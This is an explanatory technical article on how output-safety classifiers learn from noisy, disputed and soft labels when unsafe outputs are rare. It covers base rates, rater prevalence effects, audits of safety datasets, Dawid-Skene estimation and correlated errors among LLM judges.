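# Learning from noisy, probabilistic and soft labels for rare unsafe outputs

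## What makes labels for rare unsafe outputs uncertain

An output classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether text written by another AI model breaks a policy. The policy is a document, usually the developer's own, that sets out what the AI model may not produce, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. An output is unsafe if the policy in force forbids it and safe otherwise, even if it is odd or unhelpful. Output classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or other models, and those labels are often wrong, disputed or missing. These problems are worse when unsafe outputs are rare, as they normally are in a widely used chatbot.

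OpenAI offers developers one such classifier. A developer who requests generated text can also request moderation scores, and should check them before showing the text to anyone. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and is for one category of harm. In a sample result that OpenAI publishes, a text gets 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence. The developer picks a threshold, then blocks every output that scores above it or sends it to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier flags, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe.

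A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that an output is unsafe only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 95% of the outputs that score 0.95 would then be unsafe. Not all scores are guaranteed to be calibrated. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older OpenAI documentation advising developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities.

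### How a classifier learns from labels

A developer collects outputs for training and gives each one a label y. A hard label is either "unsafe" (y = 1) or "safe" (y = 0). A soft label can be any number from 0 to 1, such as 0.6 when six out of ten raters said "unsafe". The gold label comes from the most trusted procedure available, such as adjudication by experts. Developers treat it as correct, though people can still dispute it. A noisy label is any label that may differ from the gold label. A probabilistic label is a soft label that the developer intends as the probability that the gold label is "unsafe". A share of votes is not necessarily that probability. For example, ten raters who misread the same instruction can all vote "unsafe" on a safe output, which gives it a soft label of 1.0.

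Training then makes a number called the loss small. The loss measures how far the classifier's score p is from the label, and the usual choice for a yes-or-no question is cross-entropy:

ℓ(y, p) = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

When the label is "unsafe", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, using natural logarithms. The training software averages the loss over a batch of examples, adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to lower that average, and moves on to the next batch.

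The cross-entropy formula uses the label whether or not it is true. If a safe output is wrongly labelled "unsafe" and a classifier correctly scores it 0.01, the loss is 4.6, about 460 times the loss under the correct label, and the update pushes the score strongly towards the wrong answer. If the classifier cannot tell apart a large group of outputs, and a share q of them are labelled "unsafe", their average loss at score p is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)], which is lowest when p = q. The classifier therefore learns how often the labeller calls such outputs unsafe, which is the quantity a developer wants only if the labeller is right.

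Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They fit a separate small classifier to each rater's labels by minimising cross-entropy, then use it to infer what that rater was treating as unsafe.

### Mistakes, disputes and outputs that nobody read

Oesterling and colleagues showed that labels can look wrong for different reasons. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety, with gold labels from safety experts. They compared the rules that fitted each rater with the rules that fitted the gold labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response and the response was fine. Clearer instructions and better checks on raters would remove this mistake.

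Raters' careless mistakes also make labels uncertain. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classifies mistakes from momentary inattention and fatigue as random disagreement. Having several raters label the same output works well against these mistakes. If three raters each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adding raters works badly when the problem is a misread instruction, because the raters who misread it all err in the same direction.

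Other raters in DICES had flagged responses in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called these responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues think the raters had a reasonable view, since the policy left open whether changing the subject is good enough. More votes will not settle this kind of disagreement between competent people. If 60% of all competent raters would say "unsafe", a thousand votes will give a precise estimate of that share, but a majority vote will then discard the other 40% of judgements. Somebody has to decide what the policy means or, if people disagree about values rather than wording, whose judgement the classifier should follow. Alternatively, the developer can keep the split as a soft label. Oesterling and colleagues separate ambiguous wording from differing values but admit that the two are hard to tell apart,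 because clarifying a rule often means taking a side.

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they judge the same output differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Choosing the better of two answers leaves more room for taste than applying most safety rules, so the share caused by error may be different for safety labels.

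LLM judges (language models that label outputs) disagree with each other too. Oesterling and colleagues tried five, and any two of them gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of responses about drugs and weapons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeats text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, warns against counting every disagreement with a human coder as a model error, since human coders often disagree on the same texts. With only a single hard label per output, it is impossible to tell a labelling mistake from a dispute over the right label. Collecting several labels per output may help. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a diagnostic for whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth, and uses the result to choose between merging the labels and modelling their spread.

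Unreviewed outputs, which are the great majority in most deployments, are another source of uncertainty. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe forms at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. A small model screened the conversations, and a stronger one rated only those that passed. In validation, the screen passed almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any pattern studied, so slightly more than a tenth of them never reached the stronger model.

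A developer who labels unread outputs "safe" mislabels any that are unsafe. Training the raters better or rewriting the policy cannot fix these errors, because no rater saw the text. The developer has to read a sample of the unread outputs or use a training method that treats their labels as unknown. Sampling is slow, because when one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains no unsafe outputs 37% of the time. For some individual queries, harmful outputs are much rarer and may appear only after 10,000 or more samples, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

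### A million outputs, a thousand of them unsafe

An invented example illustrates the effect of rarity. A chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe, so the prevalence (or class prior, π) is 0.1%. A labeller, either a human or an LLM judge, reads every output. The labeller marks 10% of the unsafe outputs as safe (the miss rate, m) and 1% of the safe outputs as unsafe (the false-flag rate, f).

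| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The labeller is right on 989,910 outputs, or 99.0% of them. Yet only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, which is 8.3%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure directly:

precision = π(1 − m) / [ π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f ]

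Accuracy hides the problem because nearly all outputs are safe, so marking every output "safe" without reading it would give 99.9% accuracy. The "safe" labels are reliable, with about one error in 9,900. On a test set that is half unsafe, the labeller would have a precision of 98.9%, so a developer who tested it only on balanced data would not see the problem.

Reducing the labeller's miss rate would barely improve precision. Catching every unsafe output would raise it from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the false-flag rate to 0.5% instead would raise it to 15.3%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one error in 1,100 safe outputs.

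*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) treated the same base-rate arithmetic for psychological tests, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to alarms against computer break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson worried that security officers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. In training, the problem is that the flagged outputs are the classifier's only source of unsafe examples, and in the running example 92% of those outputs are safe.

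When unsafe outputs are rare, a detector can rank outputs well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a random unsafe output scores higher than a random safe one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision, the share of flagged cases that are attacks, is 7.6% when 2% of cases are attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% are.

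For simplicity, the example assumes class-conditional noise, where the chance of a labelling error depends only on whether the output is truly safe or unsafe. A recipe and a refusal to explain bomb-making would then have the same 1% chance of a false flag. False flags would be spread thinly over all safe text, and a classifier with enough data could still learn that unsafe outputs are flagged 90 times as often. But real errors tend to cluster. For example, OpenAI's *Moderation* guide cautions that a refusal can still trigger a flag. Under output-dependent noise, where the chance of error also depends on the output's content, a classifier can learn the labeller's recurring errors as if they were part of the policy.

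### Psychosis, mania and ChatGPT

Real rates can be lower than one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly active users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the 0.07% at 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

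A footnote in OpenAI's report explains that the company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, much as a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimated prevalence among messages is also one in 10,000. At that prevalence, the labeller in the running example would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones per million messages, a precision of 0.9%. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own detector, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

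These percentages describe signs of distress in conversations, not the prevalence of unsafe outputs. A user in a manic episode may well receive a careful and appropriate reply. OpenAI also reports that clinicians who judged whether a model response was desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

Much of the disagreement between clinicians, who agreed 71 to 77% of the time, is probably about what a good response is rather than the result of careless mistakes. OpenAI interprets it the same way. Suppose every response has one right verdict and each clinician misses it independently with probability e. Two clinicians then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so e would have to be between 13 and 18% to produce the observed agreement. That is a surprisingly high rate of careless mistakes for psychiatrists and psychologists. If they instead differ about what a good response is, a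 gold label from one clinician would conflict with a gold label from another on roughly a quarter of such responses.

Multiplying the published figures does not give a rate of unsafe replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that LLM-based graders passed 92.6% of the updated model's responses on mental health. However, OpenAI built that test around cases its models were handling badly, and says the test's error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

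### Where each problem enters the pipeline

Some labels are missing because someone first chooses which outputs raters will read, and that choice determines what the classifier can learn about the rest. Raters then make mistakes, at rates that vary considerably between safety datasets. Finally, disputes over the policy become apparent when several labels for the same output must be combined into one target, which can either keep the disagreement as a soft label or discard it by majority vote.

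The loss then treats that target as correct. At this stage a developer can correct for known error rates, weight some examples more than others, or adjust for prevalence. The threshold and the evaluation come last. Both need gold labels, and the rarity of unsafe outputs is again a problem. If experts review 500 outputs drawn at random from the running example, they will find an average of 0.5 unsafe outputs. If the 500 are drawn from the flagged outputs instead, the experts will find about 41, but none of the 100 that the labeller missed.

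## How labelling errors arise and how common they are

The labeller in the running example has fixed error rates, but human raters' error rates depend partly on how many unsafe outputs they have seen recently. When they have seen few, they miss a larger share of them.

### Raters miss more when there is less to find

People who rarely meet a positive case become readier to answer "negative", so they miss more positives and raise fewer false alarms. The reverse happens when positives are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), and other researchers have studied it in radiology and airport baggage screening. Raters working through similar queues tend to shift in the same direction, so adding more raters helps as little as it does when they all misread an instruction.

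*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which university students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts (cancerous cells) and normal cells. Three specialists in blood pathology had supplied the true labels. The students knew in advance what share of each block were blasts, and got no feedback during the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the images were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

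The researchers then simulated majority voting, a common remedy, by drawing seven judgments at random for each image and taking the majority. They repeated this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer errors than the average student, but at 10% prevalence it missed more blasts.

This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 in reverse. If each rater is right with probability c, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

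c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

which is greater than c when c is above one half and smaller when c is below it. Seven independent raters who each miss 10% of positives would together miss only 0.3%. If each misses 51.1%, the seven together miss 52.4%. The extra misses are few. The larger loss is that six more judgments per image bring no improvement at all.

One benefit of a shift towards "safe" is fewer false flags, which are the main cause of low precision in the running example. If the labeller became so reluctant to flag that the miss rate rose to 50% and the false-flag rate fell to 0.1%, there would be 500 correct flags and 999 false ones, and precision would rise from 8.3% to 33%. But the classifier would have only 500 correctly labelled unsafe examples to learn from instead of 900, and the 500 missed ones would train it to score unsafe text as safe.

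Experts who review only flagged outputs may see unsafe outputs about as often as the students did in the laboratory. In the running example, 8.3% of the outputs they read would be unsafe. For raters who read random traffic, the figure would be 0.1%, one hundredth of the lowest prevalence the students faced. An LLM judge that reads each output in a fresh context doesn't see the earlier outputs, so it can't adapt to how rare unsafe ones are, but several judges can still share errors for other reasons.

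### Changing the feedback and the question

Annotation companies often mix items with known answers into the work to train and score raters. A company can choose how many of these items are positive, though it doesn't control the rest of the queue. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues tested whether this choice matters. The 290 participants used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Epping and one co-author work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

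One image in three had a known answer, which the app revealed after the user responded. Users got no feedback on the rest, 20% of which were blasts in every version of the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned users to four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for two groups and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, while the other gave a probability on a slider and earned points under a rule that rewards honest probabilities.

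With 20% feedback, individual users missed around 35 to 40% of blasts and falsely flagged around 10 to 15% of normal cells, whichever way they answered. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, bringing the two rates much closer together.

The researchers next combined nine judgments per image. They used the share of "blast" votes for the yes-or-no interface and the mean probability for the other, and counted an image as a blast if the result was above one half. With 20% feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of blasts. The combined probabilities missed far fewer, probably because a user who thinks a blast is 40% likely has to vote "no" on the yes-or-no interface, and the vote doesn't record that doubt.

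Probabilities have another advantage, which is that a developer can correct them afterwards. Epping and colleagues used a correction that is linear in log odds:

log[ p′ / (1 − p′) ] = α · log[ p / (1 − p) ] + β

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. Changing α makes the probabilities more or less extreme, while β moves them all up or down. The developer chooses the α and β that best fit the images with known answers. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 1.5, a hesitant "probably not" of 0.30 rises to 0.66 and becomes a flag, while a confident "no" of 0.05 rises only to 0.19 and does not.

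With 20% feedback, correcting each user separately raised individual misses to around 60% and lowered false alarms to around 3%. Averages of the corrected answers were also too low, since roughly 75% of the images with an average between 2/7 and 3/7 were blasts. The researchers then fitted the same formula again, this time to the averages. This reduced the miss rate to around 9%, while false alarms stayed at about 3%.

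After the second, crowd-level correction, averaging more judgments again steadily lowered the miss rate, which had previously stayed near 55% however many were averaged. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual corrections are unstable because each person sees only a modest number of feedback images, whereas the crowd-level correction pools them all. They tested the crowd-level correction only on top of the individual one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the individual step is needed.

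Label errors largely carried over to models. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on each set of combined labels by minimising cross-entropy, then compared the networks' answers on unseen images with the true labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback group missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels themselves. Of the networks trained on that group's labels, those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. But every type of network was less well calibrated than its training labels, so a developer who has corrected the labels still has to check the classifier's probabilities.

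The task used medical images, so we can only infer that raters of unsafe text behave the same way. Epping and colleagues name content moderation as a field where the effect may differ. Many safety labels depend on how someone reads a policy, whereas a cell is either a blast or not. Still, the paper's advice is easy enough to follow before anyone has tested it on text. It recommends keeping one set of gold items at the real prevalence to measure error rates, and a separate set with more positives to give raters feedback.

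### What audits of safety datasets have found

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in safety datasets range from 2% to over 20%, but they measure different things. Each estimate depends on who decided that a label was wrong and how they chose which labels to examine.

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the broadest audit, used an algorithm to examine 11 sets of labels. Seven were different labels for Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, and the other four came from datasets of conversations with chatbots. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of having people judge every comment in Civil Comments ten times at roughly two million dollars. Their algorithm instead assumes that texts with similar content have the same true label. It uses disagreements between the labels of similar texts to estimate how often labels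 are wrong, and then picks out the likely errors.

On average, the algorithm marked 6.16% of labels as errors, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.1% for a dataset of harmless and harmful conversations from Anthropic. The average for the four conversation datasets, which are closer to an output classifier's input, was 9.7%. Some corrections are plainly right. For example, one reply in BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot answers, was labelled "unsafe" although it told the user that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books.

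However, Zhu and colleagues did not have people verify all of these corrections, and the assumption about neighbours is risky for rare classes. A correct "unsafe" label looks like a mistake when it is surrounded by similar but safe outputs. Labellers may also make the same error on a whole group of similar outputs, and the algorithm then finds nothing wrong because the neighbours all agree.

*Protect* (2025) also left the decision to a teacher model, a model whose answers are used to train another. The teacher changed about 21% of the labels. This is how often it disagreed with the original labels, which equals the error rate only if the teacher is always right.

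In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents debate whether a response breaks a written policy, and a third gives the verdict. The researchers reviewed responses where this verdict conflicted with the benchmark's label, and changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in their sample from BeaverTails and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in their sample from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

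Requiring three people to agree guards against hasty changes, but the auditors were assessing CourtGuard's arguments and may have found them persuasive. The procedure also allowed labels to move only towards CourtGuard's verdicts. After the audit, the accuracy of one version of CourtGuard on BeaverTails rose from 75% to 89%. The accuracy of every competing classifier rose too, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 going from 50% to 63%. The competitors' gains are some evidence that the changes were sensible, although different classifiers can make the same mistakes. Suleymanov and colleagues caution that a changed label does not mean the original was wrong, because each benchmark has its own definition of harm.

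*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for users' prompts rather than for outputs. Its developers also reviewed cases where their model disagreed with the labels, adjudicating 1,420 from an English-language benchmark. They judged the label wrong in 51.5% of these cases and the classifier wrong in 45.6%. The remaining 2.9% were too ambiguous to settle.

Nearly all of these mislabels were harmless prompts labelled harmful. The developers judged the benchmark label wrong in 77% of the cases where the classifier had apparently missed a harmful prompt, but in only 3% of its apparent false alarms. The "harmful" labels they rejected include those on "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting the labels reduced the smaller HaloGuard model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers have an interest in this result, and they judged every case against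 their own policy rather than the one the benchmark's annotators applied.

A figure like 51.5% can be far higher than the benchmark's error rate because it covers only the labels that were flagged for checking. Suppose a developer checks the labels in the running example with a classifier that has the same error rates as the labeller, 10% and 1%, and errs independently. The classifier and the labels disagree on 19,960 outputs. An audit of these disagreements would find that exactly half of the disputed labels are wrong, although only 1.0% of all labels are.

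If the classifier's errors were independent of the labelling errors, the audit would miss only 110 of the 10,090 wrong labels. But a classifier trained on the same or similar labels tends to repeat their errors, and the audit misses these because it reviews only cases where the classifier and the label disagree. To estimate how many errors remain, a developer also has to read a sample of the cases where the two agree.

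Selecting items because a model got them wrong collects mislabelled examples along with hard ones. For example, the image benchmark ImageNet-Hard contains images that a screening model had failed on, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human checks that 36% of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, had two reviewers read every example and a third settle any disagreement. This review changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels but led to 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk. The examples were synthetic and had already passed automatic filters, so the low number of safe-or-unsafe changes is weak evidence about labels on real traffic.

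All three audits that ended in a case-by-case review found too many "unsafe" labels. Four of the five changes in ATBench were from unsafe to safe, and across the eight benchmarks that Suleymanov and colleagues audited, the number of unsafe labels fell from 817 to 799. The prevalence effect, which makes raters miss unsafe outputs when they are rare, may not have applied in those eight benchmarks, because 46% of the original labels were "unsafe". Another explanation, from HaloGuard's developers, is that cautious annotators label borderline prompts as harmful. In either case, a developer should not assume that error rates from benchmarks like these also hold for random traffic.

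### High agreement with few shared flags

Without gold labels, a developer can still measure how often two labellers agree. But overall agreement, like accuracy, is a poor measure for a rare class. The 2026 ADVSAFE paper compares two judges that agreed on 90.25% of responses. One judge labelled 62 responses unsafe, but the other labelled 26 of those safe, so they agreed on only 58% of the responses the first had flagged.

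The gap widens as unsafe outputs become rarer. Two labellers with the error rates of the running example, erring independently, would agree on 98.0% of outputs. Yet the second would flag only 910 of the 10,890 outputs flagged by the first, or 8.4%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, makes the problem visible by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

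A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two labellers who each flagged 1.09% of outputs at random would agree 97.8% of the time, so kappa in this example is only 0.07.

Suleymanov and colleagues report a similar contrast among human annotators who labelled chatbot responses to several kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). For the AutoDAN jailbreak, the annotators were unanimous on 83% of responses, with a kappa of 0.77. For another jailbreak, DAN, they were unanimous on 92%, but kappa was only 0.53. If every response had three votes, these figures imply that votes on the AutoDAN responses were split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", while only about 6% of votes on the DAN responses went to the less common label, which made high unanimity easy to reach.

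Neither measure detects an error that both labellers make. If the two labellers in the running example made errors independently, they would both miss only 10 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs. If they found the same outputs difficult, they could miss as many as 100 of the same outputs, and their measured agreement would go up.

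## Combining several labels into one probability

When several labellers have judged the same output, a developer can turn their votes into one probability that the output is unsafe. Bayes' rule does this exactly if the developer knows every labeller's miss rate and false-flag rate, and if the labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. The calculation starts from the odds that a random output is unsafe and multiplies them by one factor for each vote:

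odds of unsafe = π / (1 − π) × [(1 − m) / f for each "unsafe" vote] × [m / (1 − f) for each "safe" vote]

Suppose three LLM judges read the million outputs of the running example and, like the labeller, each misses 10% of unsafe outputs and flags 1% of safe ones. An "unsafe" vote multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by 90, and a "safe" vote divides them by about 10. The odds start at 1 to 999, so two "unsafe" votes and one "safe" vote bring them to 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45%.

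| Flags out of three | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs | Probability of unsafe | Probability if 10% of outputs were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 243 | 297 | 45% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 27 | 29,374 | 0.09% | 9.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 969,329 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A majority vote would label the 1,270 outputs in the first two rows unsafe, and 77% of them are, compared with 8.3% for a single judge. The probabilities distinguish outputs with three flags, almost all of which are unsafe, from outputs with two, most of which are safe, but a majority vote gives both groups the same label.

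The majority vote also ignores prevalence. Developers often enrich their training data with unsafe examples because random traffic contains so few. In a set where 10% of outputs are unsafe, an output flagged by two of the three judges has a 98.9% probability of being unsafe, although the judges are no more accurate than before. A developer who calculates probabilities on such a set has to recalculate them with the prevalence in live traffic before using them there.

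Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which shows how much each vote weighs. The log odds start at −6.9. Each flag adds 4.5, and each "safe" vote subtracts 2.3. Judges with different error rates get different weights, so one accurate judge can outweigh two less accurate ones.

All of this assumes that every output has one right label and that a split vote means at least one rater made a mistake. If competent raters disagree about what the policy means, the proportion of votes for each label may be a better training target.

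### Estimating error rates without true labels

Developers seldom know their labellers' error rates. They could estimate them by scoring everyone against a senior expert, but Torrance (1994) points out that in medical diagnosis this generally makes junior clinicians look worse than they are, because some of their apparent errors are the senior expert's mistakes.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates from the votes alone. Their subject was patient records, where several clinicians may record different answers to the same question. For safe and unsafe outputs, the method works as follows:

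1. Give every output a starting probability of being unsafe, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each judge's error rates as if these probabilities were right. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an unsafe output and 0.3 of a safe one. A judge's miss rate is then the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that the judge marked safe, divided by the sum for all outputs.
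3. Put the new prevalence and error rates into Bayes' rule, which gives every output a new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. No round can make the observed votes less likely under the model, but the method may need many rounds, and Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". In the running example, the first round puts the prevalence at 1.09% and the miss rate at 61%, because the 29,401 outputs with a single flag each start with a one-third probability of being unsafe. After five rounds the estimated prevalence is still about 0.8%, eight times the true figure. The estimates move towards the true values, which fit the votes perfectly, but a developer who stops early gets estimates that are far off. Starting from a better guess, such as a prevalence taken from a small gold sample, saves many rounds.

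*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the same updates for language models used as annotators, and recommends them over a majority vote when the models have different error patterns.

### How many labellers the method needs

Sometimes the error rates cannot be determined from the votes, however many outputs the judges label. Suppose there is one judge, and it flags 1.09% of outputs. At least three explanations would produce the same data. The prevalence could be 0.1%, with the error rates of the running example. It could be 1.09%, with a perfect judge, or zero, with every flag false.

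Estimating the prevalence of unsafe outputs and each judge's error rates from votes alone requires at least three judges. One judge supplies one observable number, the share of outputs flagged, for three unknowns: the prevalence, the miss rate and the false-flag rate. Two judges supply three numbers for five unknowns. Three judges supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, and the equations have a solution. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) sets out the conditions under which that solution is correct. The judges must err independently given the true label, and each must be informative, meaning that it flags unsafe and safe outputs at different rates. The developer must also assume that at least one particular judge flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones. Without that assumption, a solution with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped would fit the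 votes equally well.

Two judges are enough if the developer can split the outputs into two groups with different prevalences, such as those with high and low scores from an existing classifier. This gives six observable numbers and six unknowns. Hanada and Futami trace the idea to Hui and Walter's 1980 paper on medical tests. The judges must have the same error rates in both groups. Human raters who review the groups in separate queues may break this condition, because they miss a larger share of unsafe outputs when those outputs are rare.

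Gold labels can also supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to only two LLM classifiers, which labelled code comments, and set the starting prevalences and error rates from 400 human annotations. With two classifiers and no groups, many sets of error rates fit the votes equally well, so the result depends heavily on these starting values.

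### Why few unsafe outputs make miss rates unstable

Even when the equations have one solution, a rare class makes it hard to estimate. Hanada and Futami's derivation contains a formula for how strongly two independent judges' votes move together:

covariance = (1 − m₁ − f₁)(1 − m₂ − f₂) · π(1 − π)

In the running example this comes to 0.0008. If 10% of outputs were unsafe, it would be 0.071, or 90 times as large. The algorithm estimates error rates from the labels' tendency to vary together, which sampling noise can easily hide at low prevalence.

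Miss rates are the hardest to estimate because only unsafe outputs provide information about them. A sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 10 unsafe ones, and a judge with a true miss rate of 10% would catch all ten 35% of the time and appear never to miss. The false-flag rate can be estimated to within about 0.2 percentage points because the sample contains 9,990 safe outputs. Estimating miss rates is even harder with the Dawid-Skene method, which isn't given the outputs' true labels. It has to infer misses largely from outputs on which the judges disagree, and only about five outputs in the sample would get exactly two flags.

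If a judge's estimated miss rate is zero, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by zero whenever that judge votes "safe", so one vote overrides any number of flags from other judges. To avoid such extreme estimates, the GitHub study uses smoothing, which in effect adds a few invented votes to every count before the algorithm calculates the rates.

A developer could instead estimate the error rates on an enriched set and then combine them with the real prevalence. This works only if the error rates are the same on the enriched set as on real outputs. It fails if the developer enriches the set by picking outputs that one of the judges has flagged, because that judge then appears to miss nothing.

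### Rules and keyword lists as labellers

A labeller can be a small program instead of a person or a language model. *Data Programming* (2016) proposed letting users write such programs, called labelling functions, which each label some of the data and leave the rest unlabelled. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter, with one function that returns "spam" if an email contains a link and another that returns "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contacts. For unsafe outputs, one function might check for the names of restricted chemicals and another for the usual wording of a refusal.

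Each labelling function is a poor classifier alone. As in the Dawid-Skene method, a statistical model estimates each function's accuracy from where the functions agree and disagree, then combines their votes into a probabilistic label for every output. A classifier trained on those labels can learn to recognise unsafe text that no function matched. *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021) describes a loss that gives more weight to examples with more certain labels.

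Adding a crude rule can help considerably. Suppose a keyword rule fires on 30% of unsafe outputs and 0.1% of safe ones. If it fires and there are no other labels, the output has a 23% chance of being unsafe. If one LLM judge has also flagged the output, and the rule and judge err independently, the chance is 96%. Flags from two judges are slightly weaker evidence in one respect, since a third judge's dissent could still lower the chance to 45%. When the keyword rule does not fire, that is only weak evidence of safety, because it multiplies the odds that the output is unsafe by just 0.7.

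Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel* around this method. The system also tries to estimate which labelling functions are correlated, because two keyword lists that share most of their words would otherwise count as two separate pieces of evidence. In the researchers' user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those from seven hours of hand labelling. These tests predate LLM judges, which can now serve as labelling functions.

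### When judges make the same mistakes

Because unsafe outputs are rare, the combined probability is extremely sensitive to the assumption that the judges err independently. If the three judges in the running example always err together, the second and third flags add no information, so an output with three flags has the same 8.3% chance of being unsafe as an output with one.

Much weaker dependence can also do harm. Suppose each judge still flags 1% of safe outputs, but a tenth of those false flags fall on the same outputs for all three judges, perhaps because they all misread crime fiction. The correlation between two judges' errors on safe outputs is then only 0.10. About 1,000 safe outputs get three flags, along with 729 unsafe ones, so the probability that an output with three flags is unsafe falls from 99.9% to 42%.

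Measured correlations between language models are usually higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, that paper also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

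Kim and colleagues' measure does not carry over directly to safety labels. With only two possible labels, any two judges who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. The useful question is whether they are wrong about the same outputs, which researchers measure as the correlation ρ between errors. They often convert it into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

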